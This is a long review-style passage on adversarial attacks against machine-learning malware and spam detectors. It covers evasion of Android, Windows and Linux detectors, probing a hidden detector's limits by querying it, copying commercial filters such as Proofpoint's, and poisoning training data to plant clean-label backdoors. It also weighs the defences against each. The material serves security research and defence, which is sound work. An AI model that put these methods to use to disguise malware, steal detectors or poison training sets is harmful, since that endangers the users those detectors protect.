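Here x is the original list, δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effects. In the earlier toy example, the ransomware started with a score of 3.5 and each harmless feature lowered it by 0.6, so six features were enough. Suppose each feature now needs supporting code that raises the score by 0.4. Each addition then lowers the score by only 0.2, so the attacker needs 18 features. If the supporting code raised the score by more than 0.6, every addition would make the program look more malicious. To avoid this in their experiments, Pierazzi and colleagues discarded pieces of harmless code that raised the score overall.

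An attack on a real file can provably exist only if an attack on its feature list exists under the same constraints. An attack on the feature list guarantees one on the real file only when the attacker can set every feature freely. A test on feature lists therefore shows the attacker's best case. If no permitted list evades the detector, no file built within the same limits will either, but a high success rate on lists may fall sharply when the attacker has to build real files.

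### Four conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that anyone designing an attack on real items should specify:

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker is able to make. In their own attack on Android apps, they could add code but not remove any.
- Preserved semantics means that the changed item still does what the original did. Modified ransomware must still encrypt the victim's files.
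- Plausibility means that the item looks genuine to a person who inspects it. A torch app that asks for dozens of permissions would look odd, so they let each added piece of code bring in at most one new permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives any clean-up before the detector reads the item. An earlier attack only added entries to an app's list of declared permissions and components, and a filter that removes unused permissions could undo it.

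In an extended version of the same paper, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace the fourth condition with "absent artifacts", meaning that the attack leaves no telltale traces.

Preserved semantics is hard to check because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same way. Researchers have to run the programs and compare them. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which introduced an attack on Windows detectors called MalGuise, did this by recording the sequence of requests that each program made to Windows in a sandbox. The distance between two recordings is:

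distance = edits needed to turn one sequence into the other ÷ length of the longer sequence

If the longer recording has 100 requests and 8 edits make the two match, the distance is 0.08. Malware often behaves a little differently each time it runs, so the researchers ran every original twice. They set the limit at the 99.5th percentile of the distances between those pairs of runs, and a modified program passed if its distance from the original was below the limit. By this measure, 92 to 93% of the MalGuise files that evaded a detector kept their behaviour, compared with 39 to 51% for a rival attack. The test is lenient for programs that behave consistently, though, because the most erratic originals determine the limit for every program.

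In the same study, the researchers removed redundant code and simplified each program's structure before passing it to the detector. This lowered MalGuise's success rate from 97% to 80% against one detector and from 98% to 75% against another.

### Kinds of change and ways to search for them

The least disruptive changes add content that the program never uses, such as text copied from harmless software. Others alter the file's structure, such as the names and order of its parts, or replace instructions with equivalent ones. An attacker can also transplant working code from a harmless program. Pierazzi and colleagues did this with Android apps, ensuring that the transplanted code would never run and so could not interfere with the malware.

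The researchers tested the transplants on a dataset of about 170,000 apps, with full knowledge of the two detectors they attacked: Drebin and a version of it designed to resist evasion. Every malicious app they managed to modify evaded detection, usually after a few minutes of computing, but this result leaves out apps on which their code-analysis software failed. They also installed and started the modified apps on a simulated phone, which shows that the apps were not badly damaged, but not that every malicious function still worked.

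The search used gradients, computed from the detector's weights, to find the features that would most help the file evade detection. It then chose the available pieces of code that came closest to providing those features. This method is efficient, but it requires access to the detector's internals or a good surrogate model.

An evolutionary search starts from real files instead. The program makes many modified copies of a piece of malware, keeps the ones with the lowest scores and modifies those again. Every candidate is already a file, so the program never has to turn a feature list back into one. Full genetic algorithms also combine parts of two successful candidates, a step called crossover. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Hrdonka and Jureček, 2026) leaves out crossover because combining two programs can easily produce a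 corrupted one.

In reinforcement learning, a software agent tries changes on many files and gets a reward when the detector's verdict changes, gradually learning which changes tend to work. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* uses a simple form called a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler working out which of several slot machines pays best. This method treats each change as independent of the others. Once a file evades the detector, a second stage removes any unnecessary changes, which lowers the risk of breaking the program.

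It is unclear how much reinforcement learning improves on random changes. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reviews an early reinforcement-learning system that evaded the detector it had trained on only about 2 percentage points more often than random changes did. On one set of malware, the median number of VirusTotal engines that flagged a file fell from 54 out of 65 to 26 after the agent's changes, and to 16 after random changes. The agent had apparently learned the quirks of one detector, which were of little use against the others.

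### PhantomCall and a study of Linux malware

Some newer detectors represent a program as a graph of which functions call which others. *PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack that changes this graph in Windows malware. The attack adds functions that run but don't change what the program does, and uses the detector's score after each attempt to guide the next.

The attack works partly because some detectors average over all of a program's functions. Suppose a program has 10 functions that each score 0.9 on a suspicion scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker adds 90 functions that each score 0.1, the average falls to 0.18, although the original functions are all still there. In the experiments, the attack's success rate against a detector that relies only on the call graph fell from 97% to 1% when the attack did not add functions.

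The researchers tested malware collected in 2025 against that detector and two others: MalConv, which reads raw bytes, and MalGraph, which combines the call graph with the structure inside each function. At false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%, the best version of the attack succeeded against 85 to 100% of the malware that the detectors originally caught. The table shows results at 1%. The last column gives the attack's success rate after adversarial fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained each detector further on 300 manipulated files and 300 harmless ones.

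| Detector | Attack success | Evading files that kept their behaviour | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 99.9% | 87% | 81.0% |
| MalGraph | 97.1% | 93% | 82.7% |
| Call graph only | 85.0% | 97% | 26.3% |

If the files tested in the sandbox are typical, about 82 to 90% of the malware both evaded detection and still worked (the first two columns multiplied together). But the behaviour check left out programs that did very little in the sandbox, and the researchers had removed compressed ("packed") malware from the whole experiment.

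Of the 1,706 modified programs checked, 147 failed. Many of the failed programs stored extra data at the end of their file and seem to have looked for it at a fixed position. The attack left the data intact but moved it, so the program read from the wrong place. A change can therefore break a program without altering any of its original code.

Against MalConv and MalGraph, trying many variations on each file raised the success rate by 26 to 62 percentage points over a single random attempt at each place in the program. The simplest search, which accepted only changes that lowered the detector's score, had the highest success rate in nearly every test.

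The researchers also wrote rules to catch the attack by the traces it leaves in a file's structure. One rule flagged any file with executable code outside the usual part of the file. It caught every modified sample, but also flagged 9.5% of harmless programs. Flagging any file that broke at least one of three rules raised the false positive rate to 17.4%. At those rates, a company that sees 10,000 new harmless files a day would get 950 to 1,740 false alarms. A narrower rule caught 99.9% of the samples with 0.1% false positives, but a small change to the attack reduced the rule's detection rate to 10.5%.

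Hrdonka and Jureček tested a simpler attack on Linux programs in April 2026. They trained the MalConv detector on 882 files, and it correctly flagged 155 of 160 malicious files. Their evolutionary search then got 105 of those 155 past the detector, a success rate of 67.74%.

The attacks succeeded almost entirely because of the harmless text they added. An attack that used strings typical of harmless programs succeeded 67% of the time, even when the strings came from files outside the detector's training set. Text from the manuals of common Linux commands succeeded 14% of the time, and random bytes 4%. Replacing instructions with equivalent ones never worked. The position of the strings in the file made little difference, so the detector had apparently learned to recognise harmless vocabulary, much like the spam filters that Lowd and Meek defeated with good words.

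The Linux result is weaker evidence than the PhantomCall result. Hrdonka and Jureček designed their changes to preserve each program's behaviour but left more thorough execution tests for later work, so some of the 105 files may no longer run. Their validation set also had only 110 harmless files, far too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### Why commercial engines catch more

PhantomCall did much worse against commercial antivirus engines. When the researchers scanned 5,029 of the modified files, Bitdefender missed 14%, Norton 17% and Microsoft Defender 18%. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* cites a similar rate from earlier work, 15.9%, as the best result of combining several attack tools against leading products.

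One likely reason is that the search had tuned these files against MalConv and MalGraph, not the commercial engines. Košťál and Jureček also found, with other tools, that high success against one research model did not carry over well to antivirus products. However, they cite a test of a different tool that reports success rates of 93% and 99% against two commercial products. Commercial products are therefore not immune to an attacker who can tune files against them directly.

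*PhantomCall* emphasises another explanation, that commercial engines check many things the attack doesn't change. Nearly all of the original code, text strings and imports remain in the modified file, so a signature that matches any of them can still work. Behavioural analysis, which the researchers also credit, can't explain these results because they scanned the files without running them.

The age of the malware may matter just as much. The samples dated from 2025, and the researchers installed the engines with current signatures in April 2026, so vendors had had months to analyse the originals. A new program modified in the same way would have no signature yet, so the engines might miss it far more often.

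ClamAV, a free engine that relies on signatures alone, missed 74% of the modified files. The researchers conclude that the attack breaks many byte signatures and that other layers of detection catch files the signatures miss. That may be right, but they do not report how many of the unmodified files each engine caught, so ClamAV may have missed many of the files even before they were changed.

An earlier test makes this more plausible. In 2024, *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* reported that MalGuise succeeded 32% of the time against ClamAV. The PhantomCall researchers tuned MalGuise files against other detectors, then scanned them with ClamAV, which missed 75% of them. Tuning an attack against other detectors should not make it more effective against ClamAV, so the difference probably comes from the choice of malware or from originals that ClamAV never detected.

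Microsoft's results showed the opposite pattern, with MalGuise succeeding 71 to 75% of the time in 2024 and 16% in 2026. The earlier study tested a different Microsoft product and appears to have run the search against it directly. Among the other products in 2024, success ranged from 11% for Kaspersky to 52% for McAfee. A single success rate for "commercial antivirus" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the product, the date and the method.

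Weak research models also make attacks look more effective than they are in practice. A 2018 EMBER model detected only 42.1% of a collection of 44,607 malicious files, and Košťál and Jureček were able to alter 98.4% of those detected files so that the model missed them. The 2024 version detected 97.6% of the collection and was much harder to evade. Most of the leading antivirus products also resisted the attacks fairly well, although some others on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable.

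Two other possible explanations fit the evidence poorly. One is that commercial products usually keep false positives very low, but that should make them easier to evade. PhantomCall succeeded against the call-graph detector 97% of the time when the detector's false positive rate was 0.1%, and 85% of the time when it was 1%. The other is that products tend to reveal only a verdict, while research detectors reveal a score. But with only verdicts, MalGuise's success rate fell by no more than one percentage point against two research detectors and by about 2.6 points against MalConv.

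Adding components to a malware detector does not necessarily make it harder to evade. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a system in which running the most advanced detectors on every file is impractical, so a classifier decides which specialised detectors should examine each one. An attacker can try to fool that classifier rather than the detectors, so that the right detector never examines the file.

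### What a fair test needs to report

Researchers should run modified files to check that they still work, even if they used tools designed to preserve behaviour. While preparing their dataset, Košťál and Jureček found that one tool had returned the same output for different inputs 2,475 times and returned files unchanged 502 times. They replaced these files but did not check whether the remaining files still worked.

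The success rate should count only malware that the detector caught before the attack. *Q-MALDetect* (2026), another study of Linux malware, follows this rule and reports attacks on feature lists separately from attacks on rebuilt files. However, it measures the false positive rate on the same files used to train the detector, which probably makes the rate look too low. A fair test measures false positives on harmless files that were not used in training, and reports the attack's success rate at the same detection threshold.

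Comparisons of several detectors can be unfair, because a weak detector may catch only the most obvious malware and leave the attacker with files that are harder to disguise. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) therefore attacks only malware that every detector catches when all are set to the same false positive rate. This makes the comparison fair but excludes borderline files, which may be the easiest to disguise.

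A detector can miss a new program simply because it is unfamiliar, so the dates of the malware, the training data and the signatures matter. Pierazzi and colleagues mixed apps from different dates at random to keep this effect out of their results. The PhantomCall researchers used newer malware but checked how familiar it was to the call-graph detector, and found that 95 to 97% of the labelled test samples belonged to families in the detector's training data. Age may not always matter much, since *REPLICANT* (2026) found that a gap between the training periods of the attacker's model and the target had a negligible effect.

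A report should also state how many times the attacker queried the detector for each success, and whether each reply was a score or only a verdict. PhantomCall's simplest search produced 1,234 evading files an hour against MalConv at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but only 9 an hour against the call-graph detector at 1%. Those speeds depend on the researchers' computers and on unlimited access to the detector. An attacker who can submit only a few files before a vendor notices might not complete one search.

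## Learning a hidden detector's limits by querying it

The number of queries an attacker needs depends largely on what each answer contains, but with enough queries, even verdicts alone can reveal a detector's limits.

### Scores and bare verdicts

Suppose a network detector counts how many other computers a machine contacts in an hour and raises an alarm when the count reaches a hidden limit between 1 and 1,000. An intruder who wants to explore the network as fast as possible can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range. If 500 contacts raise no alarm, the limit must be higher, so the intruder tries 750 next. Each test rules out about half of the remaining possible limits, so ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

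Now suppose the detector also shows a score that rises in a straight line with the count, and the intruder knows the alarm sounds at 0.5. A test with 100 contacts scores 0.14, and one with 200 scores 0.22. Each contact therefore adds 0.0008, and the score will reach 0.5 at 550 contacts. The intruder has found the limit with two queries instead of ten, without setting off an alarm.

Scores help an attacker even more when the detector has many features. In the earlier toy detector, which adds up weighted features, an item with no features scores −1.0 and one that only encrypts files scores 1.0, so the weight of file encryption must be 2.0. If an attacker could set each feature separately, one query per feature plus one more would reveal every weight. A linear detector that used EMBER's 2,568 features would take 2,569 queries. In a nonlinear detector, how much a feature changes the score varies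 from item to item, so the attacker has to keep measuring it.

An attacker who sees only verdicts, not scores, can start from an item at the boundary between the two verdicts, where even a small change can flip the answer. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) describe several attacks on image classifiers that work this way in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. Software is harder to change in small steps because, as Rashid and Such (2023) point out in *MalProtect*, nobody can add 5% of a function call to a program. Attackers therefore usually add whole features taken from harmless software.

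Pearce and Severi (2021), in *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, rate a bare label as "good" for the attacker, a label with its score as "better", and scores for every category as "best". In malware tests, though, scores have sometimes helped attackers only a little more than labels alone, as MalGuise's results showed. *REPLICANT* describes a label-only attack that got 78.8% of Android malware past its targets within twenty queries. An attacker only needs to find one working file that the detector labels harmless, which doesn't require knowing exactly where the boundary is.

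### Training a copy

An attacker can train a surrogate model to imitate a hidden detector. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, 2025) describes the usual method, known as model stealing, in which the attacker has the detector label many samples and then trains the surrogate on those labels. Pearce and Severi call model stealing the most fundamental attack on a machine-learning system. The attacker can then test any number of ideas on the surrogate without the vendor seeing them.

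An attack developed on a copy of a detector often works on the original too. Researchers call this transfer. It happens because the two models have learned from similar examples and labels, so they tend to treat the same features as signs of harmlessness. Suppose a copy of the toy detector identifies the right harmless features but gives the ransomware a score of 3.4 instead of 3.5, and estimates that each feature lowers it by 0.8 instead of 0.6. Adding five features lowers the copy's score to −0.6, but the original still gives 0.5 and raises an alarm. If the attacker adds two more as a safety margin, the original's score falls to −0.7 and the ransomware passes.

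*How to confuse antimalware neural networks* describes Kaspersky's tests of transfer on a neural network similar to the one in its products. Kaspersky trained the network on about 300 million files and set its detection threshold to give one false positive per 100,000 harmless files. An attack that had full access to the network and only added material to files made it miss about 89% of the malware. Kaspersky then built several copies with different numbers and sizes of layers, and trained them on files that weren't used to train the original. Attacks developed on the copies were about as successful against the original as the attack with full access, and sometimes more successful, but they needed more steps.

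Kaspersky's copies used the same features as the original detector. According to *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), surrogates in this research usually share the original's features and typically differ only in structure or in having less training data. Published transfer rates are therefore less useful for predicting how often an attacker who has to guess the features would succeed.

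Transfer can also fail because the original detector contains something the copy lacks. An antivirus product may have a signature that still matches the ransomware's original code, while a copy trained on the product's verdicts may have learned that the file is malicious without learning why. *REPLICANT* also found that random changes did as well as two earlier attacks and nearly as well as a third, which it attributes to the weakness of relying on a copy's scores.

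### The Proofpoint case

The best-known copy of a commercial detector is of Proofpoint Email Protection, a filter that companies use to screen incoming mail. Nick Landers and Will Pearce of the consultancy Silent Break Security gave a talk called *42* (2019) at the security conference DerbyCon on 7 September 2019. The code they published with it, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), was designed to copy the filter's scoring system.

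The filter wrote its scores into each email's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the researchers sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores, and trained a neural network to predict one of them from the words in a message. This score usually lay between 1 and 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They then used the network to find words that raised the score, such as "asset", and words that lowered it, such as "software". MITRE reports that malicious emails written with this knowledge received better scores from the real filter and so bypassed it.

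The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published the flaw on 30 March 2020. Its entry, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), lists the product as affected up to 8 September 2019, the day after the talk. The entry words the risk more cautiously than MITRE does, saying that a copy allows an attacker to write emails that get preferable scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails".

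Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how useful the copy was. The score was an interim result that the product did not use directly to block spam, and the engine that produced it checked only for spam, not viruses. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a second engine, which updated in real time and separately for each recipient, so what an attacker learned from one mailbox might not apply to another. The company rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low severity.

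Proofpoint accepted that all versions of Email Protection were affected. When someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, a company's mail server could return the message with the score still in its headers, so an attacker could collect scores without an account at the company. Proofpoint left customers to change their own settings. It advised them to reject such messages before they reached the mail server, and said they could also remove the scores from the headers.

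Together, these accounts show that outsiders copied part of a commercial filter and used the copy to improve their emails' scores. They are weaker evidence that malicious emails reached anyone's inbox, because a better interim score might not have changed the final verdict.

### Eleven antivirus products

In *Breaking the Black Box* (September 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues described AVHunter, a system that trains copies of antivirus products using only the products' verdicts. They tested it on 11 products, including ones from Microsoft, Kaspersky, ESET and McAfee. AVHunter trained a separate copy of each product, and the copies agreed with the originals on an average of 97.43% of the test files.

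That figure should be compared with 91.46%, the average share of files the products judged correctly, because a perfect detector that had never seen their verdicts would have agreed with them that often. For Microsoft's product, a perfect detector would have agreed on 96.67% of the files, and the copy agreed on only slightly more, 97.29%. The best evidence of copying comes from F-Prot, which judged only 66.22% of the files correctly. Its copy agreed with it on 97.88%, so the copy must also have learned most of F-Prot's mistakes.

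AVHunter also looks for decisive bytes, which an attacker could alter to make a product miss the file. Across the 11 products, an average of 93.26% of the malware samples had fewer than 20 decisive bytes, in files of up to a megabyte. Yang and colleagues checked these bytes against ClamAV's public signatures. Where they could locate the signature that had caught a file, the decisive bytes overlapped with it 97.39% of the time.

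An attack that used the copies' predictions of where the decisive bytes were fooled the real products 84% of the time, while two general-purpose attacks that used only the copies' verdicts succeeded 9% and 21% of the time. A copy can therefore agree with a product on almost every ordinary file and still be of little help in evading it. Yang and colleagues also used the predictions to trigger false alarms on harmless programs in nine of the products.

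Over seven months, the copies' average agreement with seven of the products fell only slightly, from 97.53% to 95.94%. Yang and colleagues couldn't retest the other products, which were discontinued or relied on offline tools. They also used the same test files each time, and a vendor has little reason to change its verdict on malware it already catches. The result therefore doesn't show how well an old copy would predict a product's verdicts on new malware.

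Yang and colleagues take the small number of decisive bytes as evidence that antivirus products still rely heavily on fixed patterns. They argue that false positives and maintenance costs have held back the use of learned models. The finding fits a reliance on fixed patterns, because a learned model that used evidence from the whole file should still have most of that evidence after someone alters 20 bytes. If a product then labels the file harmless, any learned model involved in the scan was not confident enough to flag it.

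However, the study covers only static scans, and as the Bad Rabbit case showed, a file that passes the first checks may still face cloud models and a sandbox. Three quarters of the samples came from two collections published in 2020 and 2021, so vendors had had years to write signatures for them. Even when a few bytes decide the verdict, the product may not be using a signature, since changing one field in a file's header can also alter what a learned model computes. Products also differ, as Cylance's reliance on its learned model shows. The finding is therefore good evidence about how products scan familiar malware on a user's computer, but weaker evidence about how they handle a new attack.

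### Making queries less useful

Proofpoint says that removing the score from the headers doesn't make the filter less effective, although customers who use the scores in other systems lose that information. But hiding the score offers limited protection, because AVHunter and the attack in *REPLICANT* needed only verdicts.

A limit on queries works better against wholesale copying than against a single evasion. AVHunter used an average of about 67 queries per piece of malware on more than 120,000 pieces. At 1,000 queries a day, the roughly 8 million queries needed for each product would take 22 years. The same limit would not stop an attacker who needs only twenty queries to get one file through. A strict limit would also obstruct large companies, which may have thousands of files to check each day, while an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts.

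Another defence looks for many slightly different versions of one item among the queries, because attackers usually submit these and most customers don't. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes how such a defence stores past queries, measures how similar each new one is to them, and rejects the query or bans the account if the similarity exceeds a threshold. One such defence, Blacklight, reduced the success rate of leading attacks on image classifiers to as low as 0%.

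The threshold can also cause false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of a security camera, whose successive images are nearly identical for innocent reasons. A software company that scans every new build of its program would also submit many similar files. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) adds that attackers can adjust the size and direction of their changes to stay below the threshold. When Feng and colleagues tested attackers who adapted in this way against four such defences, one of them designed for malware, success rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100%. Attackers can also learn from rejected queries what the defence considers too similar.

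Rashid and Such found that similarity checks worked poorly for malware detectors even before attackers adapted, because adding whole features from harmless programs changes a program more than adjusting a few pixels changes an image. Their system, MalProtect, combines several signs of an attack, including how unusual the queries are and which features they share. It examines all users' queries together, so opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker. MalProtect cut the evasion rate by more than 80% on Android and Windows malware, and they report that even an attacker who knew exactly how it worked could not significantly evade detection. However, they tested it on feature lists rather than working files, and earlier defences also looked strong until other researchers designed attacks specifically against them.

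Vendors can also make a detector's answers less consistent. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, identify accounts that seem to be copying an image classifier and give them partly random answers. They report little effect on ordinary users. In a security product, however, a random answer to a wrongly suspected customer could leave an infection undetected. Yang and colleagues suggest that antivirus vendors choose at random among several sets of patterns and update their signatures more often, but warn that some such measures may reduce accuracy or slow the product.

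If the network detector's limit changes every hour to a new random value between 500 and 600, halving no longer finds a single number. The intruder can still avoid alarms by staying below 500 contacts an hour, so the defence slows the attack somewhat but doesn't prevent it. A harmless machine that makes 550 contacts an hour will also set off an alarm in some hours and not in others, which makes the alarms harder for analysts to investigate.

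### Detectors that run on the attacker's computer

Most of these defences depend on queries passing through the vendor's servers. If an attacker can install the detector and disconnect it from the internet, the vendor sees no queries, so it can't count them, compare them or ban the account. Any limit built into the software runs on a machine the attacker controls. The attacker can also run many copies at once and keep using a version without updating it. Yang and colleagues faced no query limits on any of the 11 products they tested, and averaged less than two seconds per malware sample.

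Kaspersky notes that an attacker can also extract the model from an installed detector by studying its code, as Skylight did with Cylance's detector, and then no longer needs to build an imitation of it. Hiding the score then makes little difference, because the attacker can compute it.

Vendors can move the model to their own servers, but computers without an internet connection then lose its protection. Kaspersky also says that legal restrictions and the volume of traffic prevent companies from uploading every user's files. As a compromise, the user's computer typically extracts the features and sends only those to the server. This keeps the model hidden, but an attacker can still study the extraction code to learn which features the model uses, and can get a verdict on any file by scanning it.

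## Corrupting the data a detector learns from

Keeping a model on the vendor's servers hides it from attackers, but they may still be able to supply the files it learns from. Malware keeps changing, so a detector that never learns from new files gets steadily worse. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, note that retraining on new files gives attackers an opening, especially when the vendor gets those files from outside sources.

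### Where the files and labels come from

To retrain a detector, a vendor collects new items, labels them, trains a new version and releases it. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that a malware detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs to perform well. Harmless programs are particularly hard to cover because they include custom tools, many versions of the same product and the output of different compilers. Companies therefore often rely on shared feeds of user-uploaded files, sometimes combined with a smaller collection they have checked themselves.

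An outsider can influence each of the main sources in a different way:

| Source | What an outsider can do | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Files from customers' computers | Install the product and run chosen files | The vendor's own systems and analysts |
| Shared malware feeds | Upload any file | Usually the votes of antivirus engines |
| Votes of antivirus engines | Alter a file until the votes change | The number of engines that flag the file |
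| User reports | Report spam as legitimate, or the reverse | The reports themselves |

A file that a stranger uploads to VirusTotal can end up in a training set. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* notes that subscribers to the service's data feeds can obtain the analysed files and their reports. Several public datasets, including EMBER, take their labels from those reports.

An attacker who can write to one of these sources may want to make the detector worse in general, until its users stop relying on it. Or the attacker may plant a backdoor that leaves the detector working normally until the trigger appears.

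### Turning ordinary words into signs of spam

Some spam filters give each word a score based on how often it has appeared in past emails:

score = s ÷ (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam emails that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate emails that contain it. A score near 1 suggests spam.

Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails, and the word "quorum" appeared in 1 of the spam emails and 9 of the legitimate ones. The word's spam score is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.009) = 0.10. An attacker then sends 20 junk emails that contain the word, and the filter's owner correctly labels them as spam. The word has now appeared in 21 of 1,020 spam emails, and its score rises to 0.70. The filter is now more likely to mistake a committee meeting invitation that mentions a quorum for spam.

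The scores of common words are harder to corrupt. If "meeting" has appeared in 10 spam and 90 legitimate emails, its score also starts at 0.10, but the same 20 junk emails raise it only to 0.25.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes starts with the formula above, adjusts the scores of words it has rarely seen, and combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words in a message. It then labels the message spam, legitimate or "unsure". The researchers assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, for example every week, on all the email it receives. The attacker could choose the text of the attack emails but not the headers, and the organisation labelled every attack email as spam.

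An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's correspondence can put a whole dictionary into each email. The researchers added 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total, to a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Each attack email contained the 90,000 most common words from a collection of online discussions. The retrained filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email, so most people would gain nothing from using it.

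The figure of 1% understates how much data the attacker supplied, because the attack emails were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails combined. The experiment is also nearly two decades old, and SpamBayes relied on word statistics alone, while some other filters of the time combined them with other components.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. Before the filter learns from a new email, the defence measures how much harm that email would do. It trains small filters with and without the email and compares their errors on 50 other messages. On average, each type of dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. With a cut-off between those two numbers, the defence caught every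 dictionary email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam emails in the test.

The same defence failed against an attack meant to make the filter block one particular future email. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer can send the customer junk emails full of the names of the rival's products and staff. These words hardly occur in the messages the defence uses to measure harm, so the attack emails look no worse than other spam. In a test with 20 target emails, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in each target changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. This took 300 attack emails, sent to an inbox with 5,000 messages.

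Nelson and colleagues tried a second defence that adjusts the filter's thresholds after each retraining, reasoning that a dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate email. With the adjusted thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate email as spam. But it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox, so users would have to sort it themselves.

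### Backdoors made from correctly labelled files

Attackers can also create a backdoor using correctly labeled files. In the earlier toy example, the ransomware scores 3.5 with a detector that flags anything above 0. Suppose the detector also checks a file's header for two unusual values. It weights each value as a naive Bayes spam filter weights a word, using the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in malware to its frequency in harmless files. At first, each value appears in 2 of 1,000 malicious files and 2 of 1,000 harmless ones, so its weight is ln(0.002 ÷ 0.002) = 0.

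The attacker uploads 20 harmless programs that contain both values. After retraining, each value appears in 22 of 1,020 harmless files, and its weight falls to ln(0.002 ÷ 0.0216) = −2.4. If the attacker adds both values to the ransomware, the ransomware scores 3.5 − 4.8 = −1.3 and passes. Without them, it still scores 3.5, so a test on ordinary malware would not reveal the problem.

Researchers call this a clean-label attack because it doesn't require wrong labels. Severi and colleagues developed it because they thought attackers could not control the antivirus engines that label files in shared feeds. Their 2020 study is the standard early demonstration on malware detectors, and later work builds on it.

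Researchers tested a poisoning attack on an early version of the EMBER malware dataset, which had 600,000 labelled training files. They added a trigger made of eight features to 6,000 harmless files, or 1% of the training set. They chose the trigger using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a detector's score. A detector based on boosted decision trees and trained on the poisoned data recognised less than 3% of the malware with the same trigger, while an unpoisoned detector caught all of it. The false positive rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points.

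That result assumes that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in harmless files. The researchers' tool could reliably set only 17 of the 2,351 features in a real Windows program. With a trigger limited to those features, the poisoned detector still recognised about 56% of the triggered malware. Doubling the share of poisoned files to 2% made the attack about as strong as the unrestricted version. When the researchers ran samples of the modified programs, the harmless ones all kept their labels, but only 61 to 66% of the malware still worked as intended.

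The attacker also needs to know which features the detector uses. The weakest attacker tested knew the features but could set only 17 of them, had a fifth of the training data, and relied on a surrogate model. In that case, detection of malware carrying the trigger fell by about 11 percentage points when 1% of the training files were poisoned and by about 40 points when 4% were.

A defender can look for poisoned files before training by removing outliers, which are files that look unlike the rest. Severi and colleagues tried isolation forest, an algorithm that measures how easily a few simple splits separate one file from all the others. Against triggers made of rare values, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files, along with about 11,000 genuine harmless ones. Detection of triggered malware then recovered to 99%. But the algorithm succeeded only when it used just the 32 most important features,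 and with all the features it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

The defence also failed against a trigger made of values that often occur together in real harmless programs, removing only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files. But that trigger was much weaker, and the poisoned detector still recognised 83% of the malware that contained it. So in 2020, an attacker seemed to have to choose between a strong backdoor and one that was hard to find.

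In October 2026, Utomo and colleagues showed that this choice may not be necessary. They repeated the attack on newer data and varied which harmless files they poisoned, because files that resemble malware have more influence on the detector's decision boundary. The table shows their results on 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The last column gives the share of poisoned files that an isolation forest found.

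| Trigger values | Harmless files poisoned | Attack success | Poisoned files found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Chosen at random | 16% | 100% |
| Rare | Similar to malware | 99% | 100% |
| Often found together | Chosen at random | 11% | 3% |
| Often found together | Similar to malware | 99% | 10% |

The researchers measured attack success without first removing any files. The filter would probably have stopped both attacks that used rare values, since it found all the poisoned files in them. In the most dangerous case, the last row, it would have left about 90% of the poisoned files. Two other filters also found far fewer poisoned files when the trigger used values that often occur together.

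The stealthier trigger was less dependable on the 2018 version of EMBER, where its success rate averaged 79% but varied widely across three runs. Utomo and colleagues changed only feature lists, without building working programs, so the results probably show the attacker's best case. The older method of poisoning random files did much worse on the 2024 data than on the 2018 data, where the trigger made of rare values had succeeded 78% of the time.

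Adding more poisoned files to the training data doesn't always help the attacker. Some vendors may pair a detector with a drift detector, a second model that flags files when they differ too much from the training data for the first model's verdict to be reliable. A backdoored file then has to get past both models. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, more poisoned files sometimes reduced the attack's overall success. Because the drift detector had to learn to tell the poisoned files apart, it placed files with the trigger further from typical harmless software.

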